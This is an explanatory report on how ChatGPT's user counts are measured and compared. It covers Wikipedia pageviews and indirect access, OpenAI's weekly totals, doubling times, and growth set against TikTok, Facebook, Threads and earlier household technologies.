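# How fast ChatGPT spread, and what traffic data show about indirect use of Wikipedia

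## ChatGPT, Wikipedia and the ways their use is counted

ChatGPT is a chat program from the American company OpenAI. A person types a question or request, and a large language model (a statistical program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word) generates a written reply. OpenAI (2022) released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and warned in the same post that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. Within five days it had more than a million registered users. OpenAI now reports an audience of 1.2 billion people a week, apparently for all its products together (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

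Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Its earliest known edit dates from 15 January 2001. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, hosts it without advertising. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), reports over 66 million articles in 342 languages. The number of articles is a poor measure of use. The second-largest edition is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, because a program has been writing articles for it, and that edition has relatively few active users. Page views are a better measure. Over the past decade, people opened Wikipedia pages about 508 million times a day on average, or some 185 billion times a year, and roughly half of those views were in English. Programs such as web crawlers opened pages another 88 billion times in 2025.

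Both popular and scholarly sources describe ChatGPT's spread as unusually fast. The HISTORY.com editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, call it the "fastest growing technology product in history", and CTV News compared OpenAI's first billion users, reached less than four years after the launch, with Facebook's slower rise. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) write that "this speed of global diffusion has no precedent". Six of the paper's seven authors list an OpenAI affiliation. For this claim they cite a 2024 study by Bick and colleagues, which is also their source for a figure on ChatGPT use among US adults. A claim about the whole world needs more evidence than that study.

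The second claim is that AI is replacing Wikipedia. It is usually based on an October 2025 report from the Wikimedia Foundation that human pageviews had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. The Foundation measured the decline but inferred its cause, which it said was generative AI and AI summaries in search results. Even if it is right about both, that doesn't show whether the missing readers now get the same knowledge elsewhere.

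### From the article to the person

A reader who wants to know the height of the volcano Stromboli can find it in Wikipedia's article. They can open the article by typing its address, using Wikipedia's app, following a link from another article, or clicking Wikipedia's entry in a list of search results. All of these are direct access. Each leaves a pageview, the record of one loading of one page, because the reader's device has to request the text from Wikimedia's servers.

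Indirect access means getting information from Wikipedia through another service, without visiting Wikipedia. The most familiar example is a search page. Google often shows a panel of facts beside its results and an AI Overview, an answer written by a language model, above them. Wikipedia is among the sources mentioned most in these results. If someone reads the panel or the Overview and opens nothing, the search is called a zero-click search, and Wikimedia's servers receive no request.

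When a voice assistant reads a sentence from Wikipedia aloud, it normally generates no pageview. The article on Cleopatra seems to be an exception. Google's assistant used her as an example query, and researchers think this inflated the article's views, so Seets and colleagues left it out of their rankings.

Whether a chat assistant's use of Wikipedia is counted depends on where the reply comes from. The models behind these assistants learned partly from Wikipedia's text, so an assistant may give Stromboli's height from training alone. In that case a crawler fetched the article once, perhaps years earlier, and later questions add nothing to any count at Wikimedia. The assistant may instead look the page up when the question arrives. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search, a feature for such look-ups, in October 2024. A look-up may add an automated page load to Wikimedia's records, but a human pageview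 appears only if the person then clicks through to the source.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap does not measure how many visits websites lost to ChatGPT, because a session is a whole conversation and a query is one search. Many conversations, such as those about a draft email, also never needed a web page.

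### The units

An active user is a person or account that the publisher counts, under its own rule, at least once in a given period. According to a footnote in Chatterji and colleagues' paper, OpenAI counts each distinct email login as a logged-in user and each distinct browser cookie (a small file that a website stores in the browser) as a logged-out user. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024. Under this rule, someone who uses both a work account and a private one counts as two users, as does a logged-out visitor who clears her cookies and returns within the same period. The length of the period also matters, because a monthly count includes people who used ChatGPT in only one week of the month.

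Wikipedia uses "active user" differently, to mean an account holder who has made at least one edit in the last 30 days. There are a little over 600,000 of them. Setting that figure beside OpenAI's total therefore compares Wikipedia's editors with ChatGPT's users.

Wikipedia measures reading mainly in pageviews. Wikimedia's *Page views* defines a pageview as a successful request for a page's content, including one where the server replies that the copy stored in the reader's browser is still good. Requests from the mobile app count, but edits do not. Every load counts as a new view, even by the same person. When a reader reaches an article through a redirect, an alternative title that forwards to the real one, the view is counted for the redirect rather than the article.

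Wikimedia puts programs that identify themselves in a "spider" category and those it detects by rules of thumb in an "automated" one. A scraper that imitates a person well enough is counted as human. When ranking the most-viewed articles, Seets and colleagues also dropped any page with a mobile share below 5% or above 95%, because such lopsided traffic suggests bots.

Wikimedia also publishes counts of unique devices, because pageviews do not measure how many people visit. Wikimedia's *Unique devices* describes a method that uses a cookie to record when a device last visited. A device that last visited in the previous month adds one to both today's count and this month's, one that last visited earlier this month adds only to today's, and one that has already visited today adds to neither. A reader who uses a phone and a laptop counts as two devices, while a family sharing one tablet counts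 as one. When Wikimedia staff compared two internal reports for 2020, they found monthly averages of 1.65 billion and 2.06 billion devices. The averages differed because the reports drew on different tables.

Outside estimators prefer to count visits. A visit is one continuous session on a site and can include many pages. Similarweb, a company that sells traffic estimates, says in *Total Visits* that a visit ends after 30 minutes without activity and that a new one starts at midnight. Shi and colleagues needed a different rule for ChatGPT, because one conversation can cause many page loads. They grouped loads of the same conversation into one session unless more than an hour passed between them, and they counted separate conversations separately. Five ChatGPT conversations in one afternoon can therefore count as one visit under Similarweb's rule and five sessions under theirs.

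Writers use these words interchangeably. Under a heading about page views, Seets and colleagues write that the article on the activist Charlie Kirk received nearly 15 million "visits" on the day of his killing, by which they mean pageviews.

A referral is a visit that comes through a link on another site. Analysts usually recognise one by the referrer, the address of the previous page, which the browser passes along. Some visits have no referrer, and Shi and colleagues left these unattributed. Similarweb counts a click inside a browser extension as direct traffic, whatever site the person was on at the time.

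### Who holds the records

A company's own logs are the most complete source on its own service, but they contain almost nothing about other companies' services. Wikimedia publishes its counts daily and by article, while OpenAI chooses when to release totals and how to define them. In November 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at one-fifth of Google's, counting only requests that triggered a web search. Shi and colleagues point out that the news report of this gave no source for the Google figure. Even the detailed paper by Chatterji and colleagues covers consumer plans and leaves out the accounts that businesses and universities buy.

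Companies such as Similarweb estimate traffic for sites that don't publish their own figures. Similarweb combines analytics that millions of sites share with it, behaviour data from devices that run its consumer products, data from partners such as internet providers, and public information it collects from the web. It then extrapolates from this sample to estimate total traffic. Similarweb is more confident in its estimates for sites with over 100,000 visits a month, and both ChatGPT and Wikipedia get far more than that. The company also reports that two measurement tools running on the same site can differ by up to 30%. It has an obvious interest in making that point, but the reasons it gives are ordinary. Tools define sessions differently, only some remove bots, and site owners forget to put the tracking code on new pages.

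Some firms record the browsing of a panel of households, with their permission. Shi and colleagues used a panel from the measurement company Comscore, with between 168,467 and 238,315 active households a month. A panel can follow the same household from Google to ChatGPT to Wikipedia, which no single company's log can do. The records are clickstream data, which show the page people came from and the one they opened next. This panel covers only desktop computers in the United States and does not include the text that people typed.

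Surveys can cover any use that people remember, including use on phones and smart speakers, but they measure quantity poorly. Respondents can't say how many pages they loaded last month, and Chatterji and colleagues warn of bias in people's reports of their own AI use.

### One day in five sets of records

Suppose a woman in Chicago takes an interest in volcanoes one weekday in December. At nine in the morning she searches Google for Stromboli on her laptop, clicks through to the Wikipedia article, and five minutes later follows a link to the article on Etna. At ten past ten she opens the Stromboli article again from a bookmark. At lunch she asks the ChatGPT app on her phone why Stromboli erupts so regularly. She is logged in, sends four messages, and opens no links. That evening she searches Google on her phone for Etna's height and reads it in the AI Overview without opening a link.

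| Source | Morning, laptop: three article views | Lunch, phone: ChatGPT app | Evening, phone: search without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia's logs | 3 pageviews, 1 unique device, 1 arrival from a search engine | No human pageview; perhaps a load by a program | Nothing |
| OpenAI's logs | Nothing | 1 active user, 4 messages | Nothing |
| Similarweb, if her devices are in its sample | 2 visits, 3 pageviews | App use, but no visit to ChatGPT's website | A visit to Google, no referral |
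| US desktop panel, if her household is in it | 1 search, 1 referral, 3 page loads | Nothing | Nothing |
| A survey that evening | "Used Wikipedia": yes | "Used ChatGPT": yes | "Read an AI summary": yes, if she noticed |

Her reading of Wikipedia counts as three page views, two visits or one device. Similarweb counts two visits because more than half an hour passed before she came back. Wikimedia's daily device count rises by one, when she loads the first page, and its monthly count does not change if she had read Wikipedia on the laptop earlier in December.

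The panel data record only part of the day. They would be the most misleading of these records if read as a full account of one household.

It contains one search and one click, so she seems to click through every time, although she clicked through on only one of her two searches. It also puts her among the people who did not use ChatGPT that day.

Small changes in her habits would change the counts again. If she had also opened ChatGPT on the laptop without logging in, OpenAI would count her as two weekly users, and the panel would record a session. If she had read Wikipedia from 10:50 to 11:10 p.m., Similarweb would record two visits on two different dates, because its day ends at midnight Eastern time, which is 11 p.m. in Chicago.

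### Substitutes and complements

ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia that day depends on the counterfactual, which is what she would have done on her lunch break without ChatGPT. If she would have opened the Stromboli article a third time, the chat was a substitution, meaning that the use of one service replaced the use of another. If she would have let the question go, Wikipedia lost nothing. The chat might also have made her curious enough to read the article afterwards, which would make ChatGPT a complement, a service whose use raises the use of another. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, usually by comparing people or articles that AI affected with others that it did not.

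Chatterji and colleagues describe one class of ChatGPT messages, requests for facts such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, as "a very close substitute for web search". They base this on the content of the messages, which a language model sorted into topics. This shows that people ask ChatGPT the kinds of questions they used to ask search engines, but not that each question replaced a search. Shi and colleagues provide better evidence of replacement because they followed the same households over time. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after a household started using ChatGPT and later fell, so ChatGPT may add to searches at first and replace some of them later. ChatGPT has clearly added to Wikipedia's traffic in at least one way, since the article about it is among the most-viewed English Wikipedia articles of the past decade.

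## Establishing how many people use ChatGPT

OpenAI releases user numbers irregularly, as a round total every few months, often at a launch event. Reporters and analysts fill the gaps with estimates. These figures are enough to reconstruct a rough growth curve, but they come from different sources and don't all count the same thing.

### The 100 million of January 2023

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's audience came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not from OpenAI. In a note on 1 February 2023, they estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after its launch. The same note called it the fastest-growing consumer application ever, as Inquirer Business reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Some other accounts of the note give the figure as 123 million.

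UBS based its estimate of ChatGPT's users on outside traffic data. In *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, Carr writes that the estimate drew "in part" on figures from his company, Similarweb. The main figure was an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level.

Neither account explains how UBS got from a daily number to a monthly one, but the only unknown in the calculation is how many days the average visitor used the site that month. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes 403 million visitor-days, and dividing that by the average number of days per visitor gives the number of monthly visitors.

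| Days in January on which the average visitor used ChatGPT | Monthly visitors this implies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 202 million |
| about 3.3 | 123 million |
| about 4 | 100 million |
| 6 | 67 million |

So the famous figure implies that the average January visitor came on four days. That is plausible for a new product that many people tried once and some used daily, but two or six days would not be absurd either. UBS may instead have taken a monthly total from Similarweb, in which case the average number of days per visitor is implicit in Similarweb's extrapolation.

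Outsiders could measure ChatGPT's use well in January because it had one web address, chat.openai.com, and no official mobile app. On the busiest day, 31 January, Carr counts 28 million visits from 15.7 million unique visitors. Those figures fit well with a monthly audience in the high tens of millions or low hundreds of millions. The data don't show whether the monthly audience passed 100 million in January or in February.

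Carr also reports that traffic had grown by an average of 3.4% a day over the past month. Compounded, that rate would double traffic every three weeks. If visitors grew as fast as visits, it would also put the daily average for January at a little under 10 million visitors, well short of 13 million. The discrepancy probably arises because 3.4% is a simple average of daily percentage changes, which weekend dips inflate. For example, if a site drops from 100 visits to 80 on Saturday and recovers to 100 on Monday, the changes are −20% and +25%, which average +2.5% even though the site has not grown.

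### OpenAI's weekly counts

OpenAI mostly reports weekly user totals. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025), which covers Sam Altman's keynote at the company's developer conference, lists 100 million weekly users for 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025. The earlier figure dates from the first such conference, in November 2023. OpenAI (2025) also published the 800 million figure on its event page.

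The figures in between come mostly from second-hand reports. 문 (2026), in the Korean report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, gives 200 million for August 2024. Dataconomy's *ChatGPT reaches 800m weekly active users* (2025) gives 500 million for the end of March 2025 and nearly 700 million for August. 문 dates the 500 million to August 2025, but Dataconomy's date must be right, since Chatterji and colleagues, working from OpenAI's own records, report about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Dataconomy also misquotes Altman as saying that "more than 800 people" use ChatGPT every week, omitting "million".

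| Date | Announced or estimated users | Who counted | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 million a month (or 123 million) | UBS, partly from Similarweb data | Outside estimate, good to within a factor of about two |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | OpenAI, via Willison | Company count, rounded |
| August 2024 | 200 million a week | OpenAI, via 문 | Company count at second hand |
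| End of March 2025 | 500 million a week | OpenAI, via Dataconomy | Company count at second hand |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million a week | OpenAI | Company count, names ChatGPT and the week |
| Late February 2026 | Over 900 million a week | OpenAI, via CTV News | Company count at second hand |
| 31 July 2026 | Over 1 billion "active users" | OpenAI, via CTV News | Company count, all products, period not stated |
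| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI | Company count, product ambiguous |

Nobody outside OpenAI has audited any of the weekly counts. They are still better evidence than the UBS estimate, because OpenAI has the logs. But a company that announces totals only when they pass round numbers will not report the months when use fell.

The two figures of 100 million, ten months apart, don't show that growth stopped, because the first counts monthly users and the second weekly users. The number of weekly users at the end of January 2023 must have been between 15.7 million, the number on the busiest day, and the monthly total, so it could have grown as much as sixfold by November or barely at all.

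### Whether the 1.2 billion are all ChatGPT users

In September 2026, OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" in a sentence about opening ChatGPT to outside developers. "Collective" could mean everyone who uses any OpenAI product. According to CTV News, the July milestone did have that wider scope, covering ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, a version that can operate other applications.

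Altman made a less guarded claim on stage, that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Rocha's (2026) live report in Portuguese, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, takes its headline from this statement. *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 新浪网, also attributes the total to ChatGPT and gives a separate figure of more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex together.

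Because the second figure is so small, the ambiguity makes almost no difference to the growth curve, though it matters to anyone quoting OpenAI exactly. The least favourable assumptions are that the 1.2 billion covers everything and that none of the 35 million ever opens the ordinary ChatGPT. The latter assumption is surely false, but even if both were true, ChatGPT alone would have 1.165 billion weekly users, which still rounds to 1.2 billion.

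OpenAI was less specific in July, when it wrote that its "models now reach more than one billion active users" without saying whether it was counting weekly or monthly users. Press reports from the same days make it reasonable to read this as a weekly figure. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users, and Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, attributed the same figure to internal company data.

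### Doubling times

Doubling time, a measure of growth rate, is the number of months between two counts divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the later count over the earlier one. From November 2023 to October 2025, ChatGPT grew from 100 million to 800 million weekly users. That is three doublings in 23 months, or one every 7.7 months. From October 2025 to the end of September 2026, it grew to 1.2 billion, a factor of 1.5. That is 0.585 of a doubling in 11.8 months, and at that pace a doubling takes about 20 months.

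Rounding alone changes the second result considerably. If "over 800 million" meant 850 million, the result would be 24 months. If the latest count was really 1.25 billion, it would be 18 months. The choice of end date matters even more, as the shorter intervals show.

| Interval | Weekly users | Added per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 million | about 11 million | about 9 months |
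| August 2024 to March 2025 | 200 to 500 million | about 40 million | about 5½ months |
| March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | about 48 million | about 9 months |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | about 21 million | about 28 months |
| February to July 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | about 20 million | about 33 months |
| July to September 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | about 100 million | about 7½ months |

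The last row suggests that OpenAI added 200 million weekly users in two months, after nine months of adding some 20 million a month. Rounding can't account for the whole increase, because even if the September figure was only 1.15 billion, the gain was about 75 million a month, faster than in any earlier interval. New models, the end of the summer holidays or a change in what the company counts could each have contributed, but OpenAI's totals don't show how much each did.

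The count was still about 1.2 billion in early December, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Measured from October 2025, the doubling time is 24 months if the period ends in early December and 30 months if it ends on 31 July, before the jump. The estimate of "about 20 months" is at the fast end of the range because its period ends on the date of a conference.

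Under any of these choices, growth slowed sharply in percentage terms, but the slowdown is less clear in the number of people added. ChatGPT gained an average of about 30 million weekly users a month between November 2023 and October 2025, and about 34 million a month over the following year. That was still slower than in its best stretch, the spring and summer of 2025.

Growth had to slow eventually. If the number of users had kept doubling every 7.7 months after October 2025, it would have reached 2.3 billion by September 2026 and almost 9 billion by the end of 2027, more than the world's population. But growth slowed sooner than OpenAI had planned. The company had aimed to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, Hess reports, and got there seven months late.

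The slowdown does not show that people were leaving. The weekly total depends on how many people start, return and stop, so it can rise slowly whether few or many people are joining and leaving. It also does not measure how much each person uses the service. Someone who sent one message a week in 2024 and fifty a day in 2026 counts as one user in both years.

### What distorts the counts

OpenAI counts logins and browser cookies, so its number of users can differ from the number of people. If the average person is counted 1.1 times, because of a second account or a logged-out browser, 1.2 billion users are about 1.09 billion people. If the average is 1.2 times, they are exactly a billion. Shared accounts have the opposite effect. If one account in twenty has two people behind it, 1.2 billion accounts serve 1.26 billion people. Duplicates probably have the larger effect, since accounts are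 free and families have little reason to share one, but this is a guess. The uncertainty affects claims of a billion users more than it affects the growth rate, because a constant rate of duplication cancels out when one count is divided by another.

The rate was probably not constant. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts between its announcements of 100 million and 200 million users, so part of that doubling may be casual visitors who would previously have left at the login page. They are real users, but it became easier to be counted as one partway through the series.

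Changes of definition affect other totals too. OpenAI reported more than 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026 and more than 100 million in December, but Faisal points out that the first number covered only consumer plans, while the second also included business subscriptions. The paying base has certainly grown, but these numbers don't establish that it doubled. The change in definition also affects the comparison with weekly users, which suggests that the paying share rose from about one in eighteen to one in twelve.

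Outside estimates have a different problem because some people moved from ChatGPT's website to its apps. OpenAI released an iPhone app in May 2023 and an Android app that July. When someone switches from the website to an app, OpenAI's count stays the same, but an estimate of website visitors falls by one. Web traffic after mid-2023 therefore understates growth by an amount that depends on how many people switched. Adding separate estimates of app users does not fully fix this, because people who use both are counted twice.

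In May 2024 OpenAI also changed the site's address from chat.openai.com to chatgpt.com. Use of ChatGPT therefore appears to collapse that summer in a chart of the old address alone, and to start suddenly in a chart of the new one. Carr's figures for early 2023 are for the old address, so a series that runs from then past the change has to combine the two. Visits can be added together, but adding unique visitors would double-count anyone who used both addresses, at least in the month of the changeover.

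The most common error is to mix weekly and monthly figures. If 600 people use a service every week and another 400 use it in just one week of each four-week month, spread evenly, the service has 1,000 monthly users but 700 weekly users. The gap widens as casual use grows, so no fixed factor converts one figure into the other. Many timelines put the monthly UBS figure at the start of a chart of OpenAI's weekly totals, which overstates the starting point and makes growth through 2023 look slower than it was.

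### Surveys and rival assistants

Surveys count people rather than accounts or cookies. In early 2025, 34% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used ChatGPT, up from 23% a year earlier and 18% in the summer of 2023. The 2025 figure is about 90 million of the country's roughly 267 million adults. OpenAI was then counting about 500 million weekly users worldwide, so even if every American adult who had ever tried ChatGPT used it weekly, more than 400 million users would have to be teenagers or people in other countries. That is quite possible, but it means a US survey can check less than a fifth of the total.

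The share of Americans who told Pew they had ever used ChatGPT a little less than doubled between mid-2023 and early 2025, while OpenAI's count of weekly users grew fivefold from November 2023 to March 2025. Both can be right. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and became a daily user in 2025 adds one to the weekly count but doesn't change Pew's share. Americans may also have taken up ChatGPT earlier than the rest of the world, with slower growth afterward. The survey independently supports the claim that tens of millions of Americans had used ChatGPT by early 2025, but it can't confirm the weekly total. OpenAI's count has more than doubled since March 2025, so the survey is now well out of date.

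Rivals' totals have the same problems, and they usually count monthly users, a looser measure than weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. A weekly audience can't be larger than the monthly one, so Gemini's weekly audience is at most about 1 billion, and ChatGPT's monthly audience is at least 1.2 billion. ChatGPT is therefore ahead on either measure if both companies count in roughly the same way, but the size of its lead is unknown.

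Over that year, Gemini's count had a doubling time of about 19 months, almost the same as ChatGPT's 20. 문 blames ChatGPT's slowdown on Google and Anthropic, and CTV News also mentions stronger competition. If Gemini were growing mainly by taking users from ChatGPT, its count should have grown much faster than ChatGPT's, but it didn't, according to the announced figures. Competition may still have kept ChatGPT from gaining some users. Many people also use both and are counted in both totals.

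"User" has an even broader meaning when an assistant is built into another product. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, more than a year before ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where billions of people can reach it without having looked for a chatbot.

The services differ more in how heavily people use them than in how many users they have. In a post published when it was claiming over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said ChatGPT had six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next-largest AI app, and that people spent four times as much total time in it. OpenAI was describing its own lead and chose the measures. But if the ratios are roughly right, a typical ChatGPT user opens it considerably more often than a typical user of its nearest rival, a difference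 that comparing monthly users would miss.

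## Comparing its growth with earlier technologies

Most claims that ChatGPT is the fastest-growing product in history rest on one table, which ranks products by how long after launch they reached 100 million users. The usual entries are two months for ChatGPT, nine months for TikTok, two and a half years for Instagram, four and a half for Spotify, and about five each for Google and Facebook.

### Where the entries come from

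The first four figures come from the UBS note of February 2023 that estimated ChatGPT's audience at 100 million. Bhaimiya reports in *Fastest-growing consumer app in history* that UBS cited Similarweb for the comparison. The Google and Facebook figures appear in ZDNET's *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time*, which gives no source for them. Later tables repeat these numbers and add others, such as Visual Capitalist's figure of seven years for the World Wide Web.

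The research group AI Impacts checked part of the list against company announcements, filings and data from measurement firms. Its report, *How popular is ChatGPT?*, estimates that ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users, compared with 854 for Instagram, 1,608 for Facebook and 1,903 for Twitter. The check took only a day or two, and some of the dates are interpolated between known totals, but it broadly confirms the popular figures for Instagram and Facebook. Other tables differ by months. For Snapchat, Deccan Herald lists three years and Visual Capitalist lists three years and eight months, but both are far longer than ChatGPT's two months.

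AI Impacts also looked into the claim that ChatGPT's growth was a record. It found a remark by a UBS analyst, "We cannot remember an app scaling at this pace". The remark covered only apps the analysts could remember, but reporters turned it into a claim that ChatGPT had grown faster than any other product.

| Product | Usual figure | Origin of the figure | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2 months | UBS, partly from Similarweb data | Outside estimate of monthly users |
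| TikTok | 9 months | UBS, citing Similarweb | Leaves out the app's first year in China |
| Instagram | 2½ years | UBS, citing Similarweb | iPhone only for the first 18 months |
| Spotify | 4½ years | UBS, citing Similarweb | Fits neither the first launch nor the date of 100 million |
| Google | About 5 years | ZDNET, no source | Search needs no account, so it is unclear who counts as a user |
| Facebook | About 5 years | ZDNET, no source | Closed to the general public for the first 2½ years |

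### Launch dates

ChatGPT has an unusually clear launch date because OpenAI opened it to the public on a single day. Most of the earlier technologies it is compared with opened in stages.

Facebook took 53 months to reach 100 million users after it began at Harvard in February 2004. It admitted only students and a few other groups until September 2006, and it reached 100 million about 21 months after that.

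TikTok's owner, ByteDance, released the Chinese version, Douyin, in September 2016 and the international app a year later. The figure of nine months for TikTok to reach 100 million users makes sense only if counted from the international release. Aneja (2023) uses the same figure but dates the launch to 2016, which would mean TikTok reached 100 million users in 2017, around the time the international app was released.

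Visual Capitalist's row for Spotify is even less accurate. Spotify opened in a few European countries in October 2008, reached the United States in July 2011 and announced 100 million monthly users in June 2016, nearly eight years after its first launch and nearly five after its American one. Visual Capitalist gives a launch year of 2006 and says Spotify took four years and seven months to reach 100 million users, which would put that milestone no later than the summer of 2011.

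The table ranks products, so it is better to count from the day the public could sign up for each one. This rule helps Facebook more than it hurts any other product. In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that starting ChatGPT's count from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would add about two years. That would put ChatGPT roughly level with Instagram, but most people could not open and use GPT-3.

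### Threads and Pokémon GO

Threads, a text-based social network from Meta, passed 100 million sign-ups five days after its launch in July 2023. Almost everyone who signed up that week opened the app at least once in July, which is enough to count as a monthly active user. Threads was therefore faster than ChatGPT on the measure UBS used, despite the objection from defenders of ChatGPT's record that a sign-up is not an active user.

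Threads had a large advantage because people signed up with their Instagram accounts, and there were already more than a billion of those. It also lost many of its early users. Zuckerberg said in October 2023 that it had just under 100 million monthly users.

ChatGPT may not have held the record even before Threads. Pokémon GO, a phone game released in July 2016, reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, by AI Impacts' count. Epoch AI calls this exception debatable because the figure counts downloads rather than monthly users. Some people download an app and never open it, or install it on two phones, but ChatGPT would have matched Pokémon GO only if about half the downloads were of that kind and the game had stopped growing after 27 days. Pokémon GO also had months of publicity before release, while AI Impacts found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch.

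ChatGPT's time of two months is therefore among the shortest known, but it was probably not a record when UBS published its note and certainly isn't one now.

### Dividing by the number of internet users

A hundred million users was a much larger share of the people online in 2008 than in 2023. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, estimates that roughly 1.6 billion people were online in 2008 and 5.5 billion in 2024. A product's penetration is its number of users divided by the number of people who could have used it at the time. Internet users are only a rough stand-in for the people who could have used it, but they are a better base than a fixed number.

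The table below shows the share each earlier product had when it reached 100 million users, and how many users ChatGPT needed for the same share of 5.5 billion. The last column gives the estimated date when ChatGPT reached that number, assuming steady percentage growth between OpenAI's weekly totals.

| Product | Time to 100 million | Internet users that year | Share | ChatGPT users needed | ChatGPT's time, weekly count |
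|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon GO | 27 days | 3.3 billion | 3.0% | 167 million | about 18 months |
| TikTok | 9 months | 3.8 billion | 2.6% | 145 million | about 16 months |
| Instagram | 28 months | 2.6 billion | 3.8% | 212 million | about 22 months |
| Facebook | 53 months | 1.6 billion | 6.3% | 344 million | about 25 months |
| Twitter | 62 months | 2.2 billion | 4.5% | 250 million | about 23 months |

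ChatGPT still grew faster than Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, but its lead over Instagram shrinks from 26 months to about six, and it may fall behind TikTok. The last column overstates ChatGPT's time because it counts ChatGPT's weekly users, while the other products' totals mostly count monthly users. ChatGPT would have matched TikTok if about 145 million people had used it in August 2023, its ninth month. OpenAI published no monthly total for that August, so we don't know which grew faster. Neither ChatGPT nor the international TikTok was available in China, but excluding Chinese internet users from both calculations raises the required number only to about 147 million.

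Adjusting for the number of people online also narrows OpenAI's lead over Facebook. Facebook reached a billion monthly users in autumn 2012, eight years and eight months after its launch, and OpenAI reached a billion in three years and eight months. Facebook's billion was about 42% of the people then online, while OpenAI's is about 17%. Facebook had reached 17% in September 2009, with 300 million users, five years and seven months after its launch. Measured by the time taken to reach that share, OpenAI's lead is about two years instead of five.

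### Technologies that people had to buy

All the products discussed so far were software that reached people who already had a computer or a phone. The telephone, the personal computer and the internet required new equipment. A household that wanted a telephone needed a line to the house and people to call, and an early internet user needed a computer, a modem and a subscription.

Such technologies usually follow an S-shaped diffusion curve. Adoption starts slowly because few people know the technology and it is expensive. It speeds up as prices fall and users show it to others, and it slows again when few non-users remain. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve:

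F(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

F is the share of people who use the technology at time t, L is the ceiling that the share approaches, m is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how fast the share grows. Early on, use doubles about every 0.69/k years. Growing from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k years, so k is 0.1 for a technology that takes 44 years to do so.

Epoch AI took adoption times for earlier technologies from a chart of American households. Electricity needed around four decades to reach 70% of them, and the telephone about six. Epoch AI's trend line for the time to reach 70% falls from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If the trend had continued, a technology launched in 2022 would need about eight years to reach 10% and thirteen to reach 70%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after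 its launch, and 30% about six months later.

The 10% is plausible, but the 30% is probably too high. It comes from multiplying OpenAI's worldwide total by the American share of visits to the website. Thirty percent of the population is about 102 million people, but Pew's survey from early 2025 suggests that only about 90 million adults had ever used ChatGPT. Counting teenagers and a few months of growth could close the gap only if nearly everyone who had tried ChatGPT used it every week.

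The fitted line also has problems. Epoch AI included only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households, which excludes those that failed, and also the internet, because the data end in 2005, before it reached that level. The chart also compares household adoption of older technologies with individual use of ChatGPT. A family with one telephone counted as a whole, so the chart understates ChatGPT's lead.

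### Generative AI, the PC and the internet at the same age

The best evidence for this comparison comes from surveys that asked Americans nearly the same question about different technologies. In 1984, the US government's monthly labour survey, the Current Population Survey, began asking people whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) copied the wording in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asking "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Their survey also asks about use outside work. It defines generative AI for respondents and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, an image generator, as examples.

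Each round surveys about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64, whom the survey company Qualtrics recruits online. The panel is not a random sample of the population. The researchers set targets for age, sex, education, income and other traits, and weight the answers so that the sample matches the government survey, including its employment rates. They have asked the AI questions every quarter since August 2024. In May 2026, the latest round with published figures, 61.8% of adults used generative AI, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database. Among workers, 45.2% used it for their job.

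Bick and colleagues compare technologies at the same age by counting years from the first mass-market product. They use the IBM PC of August 1981 for the PC, the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT for generative AI. The later workplace figures for the PC and the internet come from Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026).

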